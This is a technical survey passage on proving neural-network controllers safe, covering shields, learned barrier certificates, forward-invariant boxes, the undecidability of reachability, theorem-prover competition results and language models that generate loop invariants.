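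Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple cruise control. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from each of 12,848 starting states. The policy trained without a shield crashed from 10,492 of them. The shielded policy never crashed, but it lost track of the car in front from 12,375 starting states and followed it properly from only 473, compared with 72 for the unshielded policy.

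In a second experiment, the car's position had a 5% probability of jumping by 2 units at each step, and the model did not include these jumps. Shielded policies crashed from 3 to 7 starting states, and unshielded ones from more than 10,000. The theorem doesn't apply here, so the result is only evidence that the shield tolerates small departures from the model.

In the highway study, the simulator differed from the model so much that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off almost everywhere. Prebet and colleagues replaced it with a check that the car is inside the invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. This check can detect that a car is in a dangerous position, but not that its brakes are failing. To detect such changes earlier, Mitsch suggests recording the safety margins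 during training. If the margins are consistently smaller in operation than in training, conditions have probably changed, even if no action has violated C yet.

### Staying safe under several possible models

None of these methods gives a formal guarantee if the model is wrong. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several candidate models. The system takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model when an observation contradicts it. Suppose a car's brakes can slow it at either 5 or 3 metres per second squared. At 12 metres per second it needs 14.4 or 24 metres to stop, so it has to keep 24 metres clear ahead. If it brakes fully and slows by 5 metres per second within a second, it can discard the model with weaker brakes and drive closer. The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates.

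Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, handle quantities that can take any value in a range. In one example, a train has to stop before a given point on a track of unknown slope. A fixed shield has to allow for the worst slope everywhere. Their adaptive shield estimates the slope from noisy measurements and permits more actions as the estimate improves.

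Every statistical estimate has some chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a budget ε for this risk, subtracts the risk of each new estimate, and stops updating when the budget is used up. The total risk therefore never exceeds ε, and Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for unlimited time with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the environment meets the shield's assumptions. In most of their experiments, each episode had its own budget of one in ten million. These risks add up, so after a million episodes the guaranteed limit on the total risk is 10%.

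The experiments measured what the shields cost. Neither shield allowed a single crash, in training or afterwards.

| Task | Reward without shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
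| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The fixed shield reduced the reward by a third or more in every task. It made the robot's task impossible, because a robot that cannot learn where the bridge is is never allowed to cross the river. The adaptive shield reduced the reward by about 16% on the hilly track and by much less elsewhere. Shielding increased computing time in training by at most 15%. Only 5 of the 32 proof obligations took a person real effort, and an experienced user could prove each of those in under an hour.

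Other recent shields give up the strict guarantee. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no plant model and instead learns to predict how much harm an action will cause. It limits harm only on average, and the limit depends on how accurate the predictions are. For a system that has to run for years, a limit on average harm is much weaker than an invariant.

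### Networks that keep learning

The verification theorem in the highway study applies to one fixed function g, which maps the car's inputs to the network's outputs. Retraining replaces g, so the engineer has to repeat the check on the network.

This is little extra work if an engineer retrains the network once a month. But a network that learns while driving may change its weights every few cycles, and a check takes from a minute to several hours. Even a tiny change can let the car leave J from a state at its edge. The car can instead run a verified copy of the network while a second copy learns, and switch when the second copy has passed the check. If both copies satisfy the same C throughout the same J, the car may switch at the start of any cycle, because either network preserves J from there. If the engineer proved the new copy safe with a different invariant, the car must wait until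 its state satisfies that invariant.

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and put it behind a shield. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps its shield outside the learning algorithm, so an engineer can choose or replace the learner freely. The method also improves the shield over time, using one set of data to propose each change and another to certify it.

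A change to the shield can be more dangerous than a change to the network. Suppose the car is driving at 12 metres per second with 15 metres to go, and its estimate of the braking rate falls from 5 to 4 metres per second squared. Its estimated stopping distance rises from 14.4 metres to 18, so a car that was inside J is now outside it, and by the new estimate no action can stop it in time. Feng and colleagues avoid this by requiring that new information only enlarge the invariant. They start from cautious bounds and relax them, which works for an unknown slope. Brake wear shrinks the invariant, so the initial bound has to allow for it.

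### Networks with a memory

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) defines a *memoryless* controller as one that chooses each action from the current state alone. The highway theorem also assumes a memoryless controller, since g depends only on the current input. A recurrent network also carries internal values from one cycle to the next, so it can choose different actions at the same speed and distance depending on those values.

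The simplest way to verify such a network is to treat its memory as another input and require C to hold for every possible memory value. If the check succeeds, the proof for the loop works as before. But the check may fail because of memory values that never occur together with the state being checked, just as d ≥ 0 failed because of speeds that the car never reached near the obstacle.

The engineer then has to add a condition on the memory to the invariant J. The second proof obligation grows, because the verifier must now show that each pass chooses a safe action and leaves the memory in a state J permits. The car in the crosswind was a small case of this, since its invariant needed the clause |s − y| ≤ 0.25 for the stored sensor reading s. That clause was easy to find because s has a plain meaning. A recurrent network's memory usually consists of many numbers with no such meaning, so nobody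 knows in advance what the clause should be.

A shield avoids the problem because C applies to the action, however the network chose it. If safety itself depends on the past, the shield can hold the memory instead. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield has its own memory states and explicit rules for moving between them, and the current observation and memory state determine which choices it allows. The safety analysis can then include the memory, because its states and rules are part of the model.

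## Learning an invariant for a given or jointly trained controller

A plant's physics, like a network's memory, can make an invariant hard to find. Many plants have no quantity as convenient as a stopping distance. In such cases, an engineer can train a second neural network to serve as the invariant J, instead of writing it by hand, and have a verifier check it.

### An invariant given by the sign of a function

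A *barrier certificate* is a function h of the state that is positive in every unsafe state and never becomes positive during a run, so h ≤ 0 is an invariant that excludes every unsafe state. For the braking car, h = v² − 2Bd is a barrier certificate, since v² ≤ 2Bd was the main part of J.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions for a plant that moves continuously. Each corresponds to one of the proof obligations:

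| Condition on h | Proof obligation |
|---|---|
| h ≤ 0 in every starting state | 1: the start condition implies J |
| Wherever h = 0, h is decreasing | 2: the motion preserves J |
| h > 0 in every unsafe state | 3: J implies safety |

The second condition requires h to decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. It applies only there because h cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero. A rate of change of zero is not enough. For example, if x grows at rate 1 and h = x³, the rate of change of h is 3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0, yet x still crosses it.

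This strictness excludes some safe systems. When a car is parked, any function of its state has a rate of change of zero. Between a parking position short of the obstacle and one beyond it, h must change sign, and the second condition fails for a car parked at that point. Taken literally, the conditions therefore admit no certificate for a car that can stop. The rule for differential invariants avoids this problem because it allows a rate of zero but checks the rate everywhere the motion can go. Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that there may be several such rules for the same property and plant.

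The conditions also assume that the controller reacts at every instant. If it acts only once per control cycle, the second condition has to guarantee that if h ≤ 0 at the start of a cycle, h stays ≤ 0 until the next decision.

### Training against a verifier

Abate describes a method in which one program, the learner, trains a candidate certificate on sampled states, and another, the verifier, uses the full model to search all states for a violation. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and retrains the certificate.

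An invented example shows why the verifier is necessary. A network brakes at 5 metres per second squared, except at speeds between 11.9 and 12.1 metres per second, where it brakes at only 2. The car starts at least 60 metres from the obstacle, at up to 15 metres per second. The learner searches for a certificate of the form h = v² − c·d, and h must decrease on the boundary whenever the car is moving.

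The learner samples speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres per second and picks c = 9. At each of these speeds the rate of change of h is

`2v · (−5) + 9v = −v`

so the candidate fits all the data. But the verifier finds the state v = 12, d = 16, which lies on the boundary because 144 = 9 · 16. The network brakes at only 2 there, and h grows at the rate 2 · 12 · (−2) + 9 · 12 = 60. The candidate is therefore not a barrier certificate, although it made no errors on the samples. More samples would make such a miss less likely, but any finite number leaves infinitely many states unchecked.

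The car would stop safely from this state, so the problem is the candidate. After the learner adds the state to its data, c must be below 4. The starting states require c to be at least 3.75, because 15² = 3.75 · 60. The learner picks 3.8, the verifier finds no further counterexample, and the proof is complete.

The certified region is now much smaller than it needs to be. With c = 3.8, a car at 15 metres per second needs a gap of 59 metres to be inside the region, although it can stop in just over 23 metres. The weak braking near 12 metres per second adds only about 70 centimetres to the stopping distance, but the learner could adjust only c, so it had to shrink the region at every speed. A neural network can adjust the boundary near that speed without changing it elsewhere, which is the main reason for using networks as certificates.

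The loop may also never finish. If the verifier keeps finding counterexamples, the certificate network may be too small, the training may be stuck, or the controller may have no invariant that covers the starting states. The counterexamples alone don't show which is the cause.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two programs into one. Their training passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single points and computes bounds on h for each set. The loss, the number that training minimizes, is positive whenever these bounds allow a violation, for example when the lower bound on h over the unsafe states is zero or negative. A loss of zero proves the certificate, so no separate check is needed. In the example above, a set that covers speeds from 11 to 13 would include the weak braking, so the bounds would account for it.

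The boundary h = 0 is awkward to handle because it moves whenever training changes the network's weights, so the program has to find it again in every round. It splits the state space into pieces and discards those where the bounds show that h cannot be zero.

### Changing the controller or leaving it alone

When the verifier reports the state at 12 metres per second, the learner can either shrink the certified region or train the controller to brake harder at that speed. In *joint training*, the learner adjusts the controller and the certificate together. Abate cites work by Edwards and colleagues that produces both at once, for safety and several other properties.

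Joint training makes the search easier because it can repair a bad controller, which may have no invariant. But it also changes the controller, which may then be less comfortable or use more fuel than the one its designers had tuned. This is acceptable during design. A regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer cannot change it and has to find an invariant for the controller as it is, a problem called *certification*.

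*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* also takes the controller as given but starts from an invariant that a person has chosen. If the network brakes slightly too gently at the edge of that invariant, a method that searches for an invariant to fit the network could instead find a smaller region and certify the network there.

### Making a box invariant

In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) approach certification by looking for a *forward-invariant set*, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. They combine the controller and the plant into a single function that maps the state at one sampling time to the state at the next. If this function maps a set into itself, a system that starts in the set stays there forever, by the same induction as in the invariant rule.

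The network verifier α,β-CROWN can prove such a statement for a box, a set in which each quantity has its own fixed range, but boxes are rarely invariant. In another invented example, a cart at position p moves by v in each step, and its controller then sets the new v to minus half the new position. The cart quickly settles at zero, but the box in which p and v both lie between −1 and 1 is not invariant, because from p = 1 and v = 1 the cart moves to p = 2. Every box that allows movement has such a corner, where the cart is at the edge and heading outward.

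The same cart has an invariant box in the coordinates p + v and p + 2v. Each step halves the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, so if both start between −1 and 1, they stay there. This region is a square in the new coordinates and a slanted parallelogram in terms of p and v. Harapanahalli and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how to check slanted boxes for systems with neural controllers. According to Song and colleagues, that method gives no guidance on where to look next if a candidate fails.

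Song and colleagues train an *invertible network* to find the coordinates. The network maps each state to a new point and can map that point back to the state. If a box is invariant in the new coordinates, the corresponding region is invariant in the old ones. That region may be curved, because the mapping can bend space as well as slant it.

They fix the box first, with every new coordinate between −1 and 1, and adjust only the invertible network. In each round of training, they sample points inside the box and on its surface, add points from a search for the worst violations, and reuse difficult points from earlier rounds. They follow each point for three steps and penalise any that leaves a box 0.5% smaller than the real one. Once no sampled point leaves the real box, they use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that no point in the box can leave it in one step. The function being checked converts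 a point back to a state, applies the controller and the plant, and converts the resulting state to the new coordinates.

The 45 test systems consisted of three plants with different trained controllers. For each plant, experts specified a box that the invariant region should ideally match.

| Plant | Controllers | Dimensions of the state | Neurons per controller | Controllers certified | Volume of the region, compared with the experts' box |
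|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2 | 128 | 20 | 52% to 73% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 20 | 4 | 128 | 20 | 4% to 150% |
| Aircraft that takes off vertically | 5 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.025% |

The method found a region for all 45, while the baseline found none. The baseline was a joint training method by Yang and colleagues, which Song and colleagues modified to keep the controller fixed. They note that Yang and colleagues did not design it for this problem, so its failure mainly shows that joint training depends on adjusting the controller. The new method was also faster on the pendulums and carts. On the aircraft the baseline finished sooner, partly because it soon stopped without finding a region.

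The sizes of the invariant regions are more informative than the fact that all 45 controllers were certified, because a controller that reliably brings a plant to rest at some point usually has tiny invariant regions around that point. The training penalises points that leave the box and regions that are off centre, but it does not reward large regions.

The aircraft regions have roughly 1/4,000 of the volume that the experts wanted. In six dimensions, volume exaggerates the shortfall, since a box with sides a quarter as long has 1/4,096 of the volume. Along each dimension separately, the regions cover between 16% and 135% of the desired range. But a typical region fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it, so it must be thin and slanted, like an extreme version of the cart's parallelogram. An aircraft can therefore have an acceptable position, speed and angle, each taken alone,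 and still be outside the region. To determine whether the aircraft is inside, its computer has to run the state through the invertible network and check that all six outputs lie between −1 and 1.

### What the box proof leaves open

Song and colleagues did not specify any unsafe states in the trials, so the proofs establish only the second obligation. A regulator would still have to show that the region contains the starting states and no unsafe ones.

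The proofs also don't directly cover the time between samples. They show that the system is inside the region whenever the controller reads the sensors, but the plant may leave the region and return before the next reading. Proofs in differential dynamic logic cover the time between samples as well.

Song and colleagues account for motion between samples by bounding how far the state can move in that time. If a pendulum turns at no more than 2 radians per second and its controller acts 20 times per second, the angle can change by at most 0.1 radians between readings. Enlarging the region by this amount in each direction gives a set that the system never leaves, and this larger set must avoid the unsafe states. They assume that standard methods can supply the bound, but do not calculate it for the 45 systems. They suggest that engineers can ignore the enlargement in practice if the sampling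 period is short enough. This may be reasonable, but the result is then no longer a proof about continuous motion.

The bound also assumes that the step-by-step model gives the correct state at each sample. If the model only approximates the differential equations, as the highway simulator did, the proof has to allow for that error.

### Certificates that leave the choice of action open

Another kind of certificate, called a *control barrier function*, shows that a safe action exists in every state of a region, but not which action a controller will take. With h ≤ 0 inside the region, as before, some available action must keep the rate of change of h at or below −αh, where α is a positive constant. This lets h rise toward zero, but the limit on how fast it can rise shrinks as it gets closer. A rate of zero always meets this condition inside the region, so v² − 2Bd meets it under full braking,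 even for a parked car.

To verify a neural network that serves as h, earlier tools gave the exact condition to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, such as dReal. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace that condition with a linear one that is easier to check. The condition involves the network's slopes as well as its output, because the slopes determine how fast h changes as the state moves. Vertovec and colleagues therefore extend bound propagation to the slopes and combine the result with bounds on the plant's motion. Where the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the program splits that part of the state space and checks each piece.

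The tests covered plants with two to four dimensions. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. dReal timed out on two other networks, including one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds. Running time also depended on factors other than network size, since another certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes, more than a thousand times as long as the fastest. For that certificate, the program had to examine about 3 million pieces of the state space.

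None of this shows that a particular trained controller is safe, because the controller might not choose a safe action. But the inequality on the rate of h defines which actions are allowed in each state, so it amounts to a learned control envelope. A shield can enforce it, or a network verifier can check whether the controller always obeys it. If the controller acts only once per cycle, the inequality needs an extra margin for the time until the next decision.

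### Neural invariants for digital circuits

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train neural networks to serve as invariants for digital circuits. A circuit's state is a finite set of bits that changes at each clock tick, so the verifier needs no bounds on differential equations. The circuits have no learned parts, and the network is used only in the proof.

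The network gives each state a whole-number score, and the invariant consists of all states that score at most κ, which is also learned. Starting states must score at most κ, and no step from a state in the invariant may raise the score. To cover the third obligation, the method pairs the circuit with a small automaton that detects violations of the specification. Whenever the automaton signals a violation, the next step must lower the score by at least one. A broken safety property stays broken, so the score would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible with finitely many states. Therefore, no state in which the property is broken can belong to the invariant.

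The falling score can also prove that something eventually happens. In one example, a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one at each tick. A signal a is on while the counter is below 60, and a signal b is on when it equals 60. The specification requires b to come on eventually and a to stay on until then. A suitable score starts at 61 and falls by one per tick until b comes on. Bohrer and Platzer needed the same kind of countdown to prove that a vehicle reaches its goal.

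Giacobbe and colleagues start training with no data, and every example comes from a counterexample. They use a constraint solver, rather than the usual gradual adjustment of weights, to look for whole-number weights that satisfy the conditions on all the examples so far. If the solver shows that there are none, either the network is too small or no suitable network exists, and the program adds a neuron. In an ablation test, scores without hidden neurons were enough for 48% of the tasks, while the full method solved 87%.

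They compared the method with three established tools on 634 tasks, with a limit of five hours for each.

| Tool | Safety only (206 tasks) | Eventual progress only (219 tasks) | Both (209 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 190 | 192 | 172 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 |

Two of the older tools solved every task that required only a proof of safety, which is what a loop invariant provides. The neural method missed 16 of these tasks, all from the same circuit design, but did better on tasks that also required a measure of progress. The results show that a neural network can represent an invariant in a sound proof, but they give no reason to prefer one where conventional tools already work. Those tools cannot be applied directly to a car or an aircraft, because its state includes continuously varying quantities.

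### Replacing the network with a readable program

An earlier alternative is to train a network as usual, then fit a short program to its decisions and use that program as the controller. The program might be a decision tree or a few rules with simple formulas. A person can read it, and tools not designed for neural networks can search for its invariant.

A proof about the program does not cover the network it imitates, so the program has to drive the car, or at least serve as the fallback when the network's output is unsafe. If a short program cannot imitate the network well, the car loses some of the network's performance. A readable program can still be unsafe, as the robot's simple rule about obstacles 5 units away was.

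### Is an opaque invariant any use?

Certifying one network with another may seem pointless, because the engineer could not tell from the controller's weights whether the car was safe, and the second network's weights are just as hard to read.

But the verifier can check the certificate without anyone reading it. It only has to show that no single step leads out of the region. The training process that produced the certificate doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the verifier rejects an invalid certificate, as it rejected c = 9 in the example. The argument relies on the verifier and the plant model, as it does when a network verifier checks a controller against an invariant written by a person.

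A readable invariant has other advantages. The condition v² ≤ 2Bd holds for every braking rate B, so an engineer who fits new brakes only has to insert the new value. A certificate trained for one braking rate may need retraining for another. The engineer can also see from the formula what to change if the car needs more room. These are good reasons to prefer a formula when one is available, but a neural certificate that has passed its check proves safety just as well.

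The more serious problem is that a valid invariant region may be too small for the car or aircraft to do its job inside it. We can judge a region's size by comparing it with the largest one possible, the *maximal controlled invariant set*, which contains every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its limits for ever. For the braking car, this set is v² ≤ 2Bd, and a controller that brakes more gently than it could has a smaller invariant.

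Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, calculate inner and outer limits on this set. For the inner limit, they start with all permitted states and divide them into boxes. If the program finds no single action that keeps every state in a box inside the remaining boxes, it splits the box into smaller pieces and discards those that still fail the test. Each removal can make other boxes fail, so they repeat the process until nothing changes. The remaining boxes form an invariant region. For the outer limit, they exclude boxes from which every possible action eventually leads out of bounds. The true set lies between the two limits, and smaller boxes narrow the gap.

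Each box has infinitely many possible actions, but Ye and colleagues need to test only finitely many because their bounds on the next state shift linearly with the action. The test result can change only when a bound crosses the edge of a box, so one test covers all the actions between two crossings.

The two examples are both two-dimensional. The first is a car that has to stay in its lane while steering by at most 5 or 10 degrees. Computing the invariant region took less than 4 seconds with up to 1,024 divisions per side. The second is a vehicle moving through a turbulent flow, which took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions and 34 minutes with 4,096. In both cases the neural network is part of the plant model, imitating the car's motion or the flow, and the controller is not specified. The results apply to the learned model, and a real car may differ from it.

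Song and colleagues acknowledge that their region sizes would be more informative if the largest possible size were known, and leave that calculation to future work. A method like that of Ye and colleagues might find this maximum for the pendulum. The aircraft problem has six dimensions, and a full grid with 1,024 divisions per side would contain about 10¹⁸ boxes. Splitting boxes only where necessary avoids many of these boxes, but Ye and colleagues report no example with more than two dimensions. It is therefore unclear whether the aircraft regions are so thin because of the aircraft's physics, its controllers or the search method.

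## How far invariant search can be automated

Every safe loop has an invariant, namely the set of states from which the loop stays safe. An automated search can still fail, either because no usable formula describes a suitable invariant or because the search takes too long. Theory partly settles whether such a formula exists, but experiments are needed to learn whether a search can find it in reasonable time.

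### A controller that runs a program

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that reachability is undecidable for a ReLU network in a loop, even when the physics is simple. The plant only stores the network's three outputs and returns them as its next inputs.

The network simulates a *two-counter machine*, a computer whose only memory is two whole numbers. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever reaches its last line, STOP.

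The three numbers in the loop are the current line and the two counters, and each pass carries out one instruction. The network therefore has to detect which line it is on. For whole numbers, the expression

`ReLU(1 − ReLU(line − 7) − ReLU(7 − line))`

equals 1 on line 7 and 0 on every other line. If line 7 is an instruction to add 1 to the first counter, the network adds this expression to that counter. Similar pieces handle the other instructions. If STOP counts as the unsafe state, the loop is safe exactly when the program never stops, so no algorithm can decide safety for all such loops. Six hidden layers with whole-number weights are enough. A single wide hidden layer is also enough if each instruction takes seven passes.

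For a single pass through the network, the corresponding question is hard but decidable. The repetition makes it undecidable.

For a class of plants that includes models of adaptive cruise control, proving safety is harder than finding crashes. Schilling and Zimmermann show that a program that searches one pass of the loop after another will eventually find a crash if one is possible. If the loop is safe, the search may run forever.

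Because safety is undecidable for loops that imitate counter machines, some safe loops have no invariant that real arithmetic can express. If every safe loop had one, a second program could run alongside the search for crashes and find it by trying every formula of real arithmetic as J, since an algorithm can check all three proof obligations for any such formula on these loops. One of the two programs would always finish, so safety would be decidable. Where no such invariant exists, a person could not write down a formula like v² ≤ 2Bd either.

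Schilling and Zimmermann designed their networks to behave like computers, but there is no particular reason to expect a trained cruise control to do so.

### What completeness adds

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no workable set of proof rules can be sound and also prove every truth about hybrid systems. But Platzer proved a weaker property, called *relative completeness*, for the rules of differential dynamic logic: they would prove every true statement about hybrid systems if we could prove every true statement about differential equations. *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) later showed that being able to prove every true statement about discrete programs would also be enough.

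The newer result is surprising because programs run in discrete steps, while physical motion is continuous. Platzer replaces the motion x′ = f(x) by many small steps x := x + h·f(x) and has to control the resulting error. For example, the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x describe a point moving in a circle. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h², so the approximation spirals outward. If x² + y² starts at 1, it passes 1.1 after one second with steps of 0.1, and after about 9.5 seconds with steps of 0.01. No step size keeps the error small forever, but a small enough step does so for any given period. Platzer therefore fixes the period first in the axiom and then chooses the step size.

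So combining software with physics adds no difficulty of its own to invariant search, and any better method for handling either one carries over to the combined system. Statements about differential equations can also describe an invariant of every safe hybrid system, including systems that have no invariant expressible in real arithmetic. But proving the three obligations for such an invariant may require facts about differential equations that nobody can prove.

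### Does undecidability call for a person?

If a person can prove a system safe in KeYmaera X, a program can too. The person's proof is a finite text, and a program that submits every possible text to KeYmaera X, starting with the shortest, would eventually submit that one. Bohrer and Platzer derived their 2021 claim that "human proof insight is required for proofs to scale" from undecidability, but undecidability alone doesn't show that a person is needed.

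The only advantage people could have over programs in finding invariants is speed. The program that tries every text is too slow to be practical, so the important words in the 2021 claim are "to scale". Whether people find invariants faster than the best programs is an empirical question that undecidability doesn't answer.

### Computing an invariant from the model

*Fixed-point search*, which Ye and colleagues carried out with boxes, starts with the safety property and repeatedly removes the states from which the controller cannot stay in the remaining set for one more pass. For the braking car with B = 5 and T = 1, the gap that the search requires at 20 metres per second grows as follows:

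| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required gap (m) | 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 | 40 |

The search reaches the right value, v²/(2B) = 40, in four rounds. At 60 metres per second it needs twelve, and if the model has no top speed, the search never ends. A person may guess the general formula from the first few rounds, but the basic search has no step for doing so. According to the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Mitsch, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2020), the older prover KeYmaera 3 generated both loop and differential invariants with a simple, fast fixed-point loop.

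*Polynomial templates* avoid the endless rounds by fixing the shape of the answer in advance. In an invented example, a plant moves according to x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y, and the template for the barrier certificate is h = x² + p·y² − 1, with p still open. The rate of change of h is

`−2x² + 4xy − 2p·y² = −2(x − y)² − 2(p − 1)y²`

Squares are never negative, so for any p above 1, h decreases everywhere except at the origin. The ellipse h ≤ 0 is then an invariant. Optimisation software can find coefficients that make a polynomial a *sum of squares* like this one, which is much easier than finding coefficients that only make it nonnegative. The method misses some valid certificates because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

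*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of dimensions and that the method usually handles only polynomials of low degree. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,001 in ten. Rounding is another problem. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked the output of a tool that combines small neural networks with sums of squares. The tool had reported success on seven of eight systems, but only three of the seven certificates passed a strict check.

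KeYmaera X uses a program called Pegasus to find invariants for the continuous part of a pass through the loop. Pegasus examines the differential equations and picks methods that suit them. It can search for barrier certificates using sum-of-squares or linear programming. It can also divide the state space into cells and determine which transitions between them are possible.

Pegasus also looks for *Darboux polynomials*, whose rate of change is a multiple of the polynomial itself. For x′ = −x, the polynomial x qualifies because its rate of change is −1 times x. If x is ever zero it stays zero, so it can never change sign. This proves that x stays positive, which the basic differential-invariant rule could prove only with an extra ghost variable. KeYmaera X rechecks everything Pegasus proposes, so a rounding error in the search cannot produce a false proof.

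A weak candidate may also become provable if the proof considers several passes together. *K-induction* requires that the condition hold on the first k passes, and that whenever it holds on k passes in a row, it also hold on the next. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. Suppose an infusion pump stores three doses and gives them in rotation, one per pass, and safety means that no dose exceeds 10 units. One safe dose doesn't guarantee that the next is safe, because the next stored value could be 50. But after three safe doses in a row, the pump has given every stored dose, so the fourth is also safe. The safety property can therefore be proved with k = 3 without any further condition.

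K-induction does not prove d ≥ 0 for the braking car either. The opponent can choose passes of zero length, so the car can stay at a gap of 5 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second for k passes. Each of these passes satisfies d ≥ 0, but if the next one lasts a second, it ends in a collision. A larger k can help only if the model sets a minimum length for each pass and a top speed for the car.

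*CESAR*, which fills in the missing parts of a control envelope, simplifies the game between controller and opponent. It first computes the states from which the system stays safe if the controller picks a single action and keeps it forever. For full braking, these are the states where v² ≤ 2Bd, and CESAR finds this condition in one step because it doesn't have to consider repeated decisions. If one action isn't enough, CESAR lets the controller switch a limited number of times, which enlarges the region. It can then analyse an opposing version of the game to check whether the resulting envelope is the most permissive possible.

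### What the competitions measured

The annual competition that compares tools for bounded-time reachability also has a category for theorem provers, in which KeYmaera X runs on each problem in three modes. In automatic mode it receives only the model and the property. In hints mode it also receives facts such as loop invariants, and in scripted mode a person has written much of the proof. The counts below come from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and the following year's report on theorem proving (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

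| Problems | Automatic 2025 | Automatic 2026 | Hints 2025 | Hints 2026 | Scripts 2025 | Scripts 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems (61) | 50 | 50 | 52 | 49 | 60 | 60 |
| Nonlinear continuous motion (141) | 59 | 85 | 96 | 56 | 107 | 101 |
| Hybrid games (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Trains, aircraft and robots (8) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Across all 213 problems, the number of proofs in automatic mode rose from 116 to 142, and scripted mode produced 172 in 2026. The numbers in the hints columns fell because, after a change to its command-line interface, KeYmaera X no longer falls back on full automation when a user's hint fails. The 2026 hints results are therefore of little use for judging the value of an invariant.

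All the gain in automatic mode came from problems without a control loop. The organisers attribute it to better automation, although the computer and some of the supporting software also changed between the two years. The automatic score on the train, aircraft and robot problems, which are closest to real applications, stayed at five of eight.

The 2025 column for hints shows that they solved only one further case study. The other two required scripts because their arithmetic was more complex, so the prover needed more than an invariant to complete those proofs.

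People also fail to find invariants for some of these problems. Another tool, HHLPy, requires its users to supply the invariants and the proof rules for differential equations. It proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear problems in both years. Its developers had not found a suitable invariant for most of the other 38.

When people do find one, they sometimes hardly need to look beyond the model. In one of the 2025 examples, a pendulum receives pushes and must never swing above the horizontal. If θ is its angle, w its angular velocity, L the length of its rod and g gravity, the controller allows a push p only if

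`(w − p)²/2 < (g/L)·cos θ`

The main part of the loop invariant is that the pendulum has too little energy to reach the horizontal:

`(g/L)(1 − cos θ) + w²/2 < g/L`

Adding (g/L)(1 − cos θ) to both sides of the controller's test gives this inequality for the velocity after the push. Between pushes, friction only removes energy, so the inequality still holds. A program that tried rearranged versions of the model's tests as invariants would have a good chance of finding this one.

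A water tank example in the 2026 report shows how the work is often divided between people and software. The tank's level rises by 10 units per second when the valve is open and falls by 8 or 10 when it is closed. No single invariant covered all three kinds of motion, so people split them up and wrote conditions for each. HHLPy then generated more than 690 proof obligations and proved them all automatically, establishing that the level always stays between 190 and 1,100.

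### Language models on program loops

Language models can make the guesses that symbolic methods lack, and a checker can reject the bad ones. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary program loops without physics. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) collects several results:

| Test set | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 106 C programs | GPT-3.5, basic prompt, 15 attempts | 50.5% |
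| The same 106 | also with invariant patterns, reused candidates and feedback from the verifier | 84.9% |
| 316 C programs | combining candidates from failed attempts | 97.8% |
| Code2Inv | reasoning models with a constraint solver | 100% |

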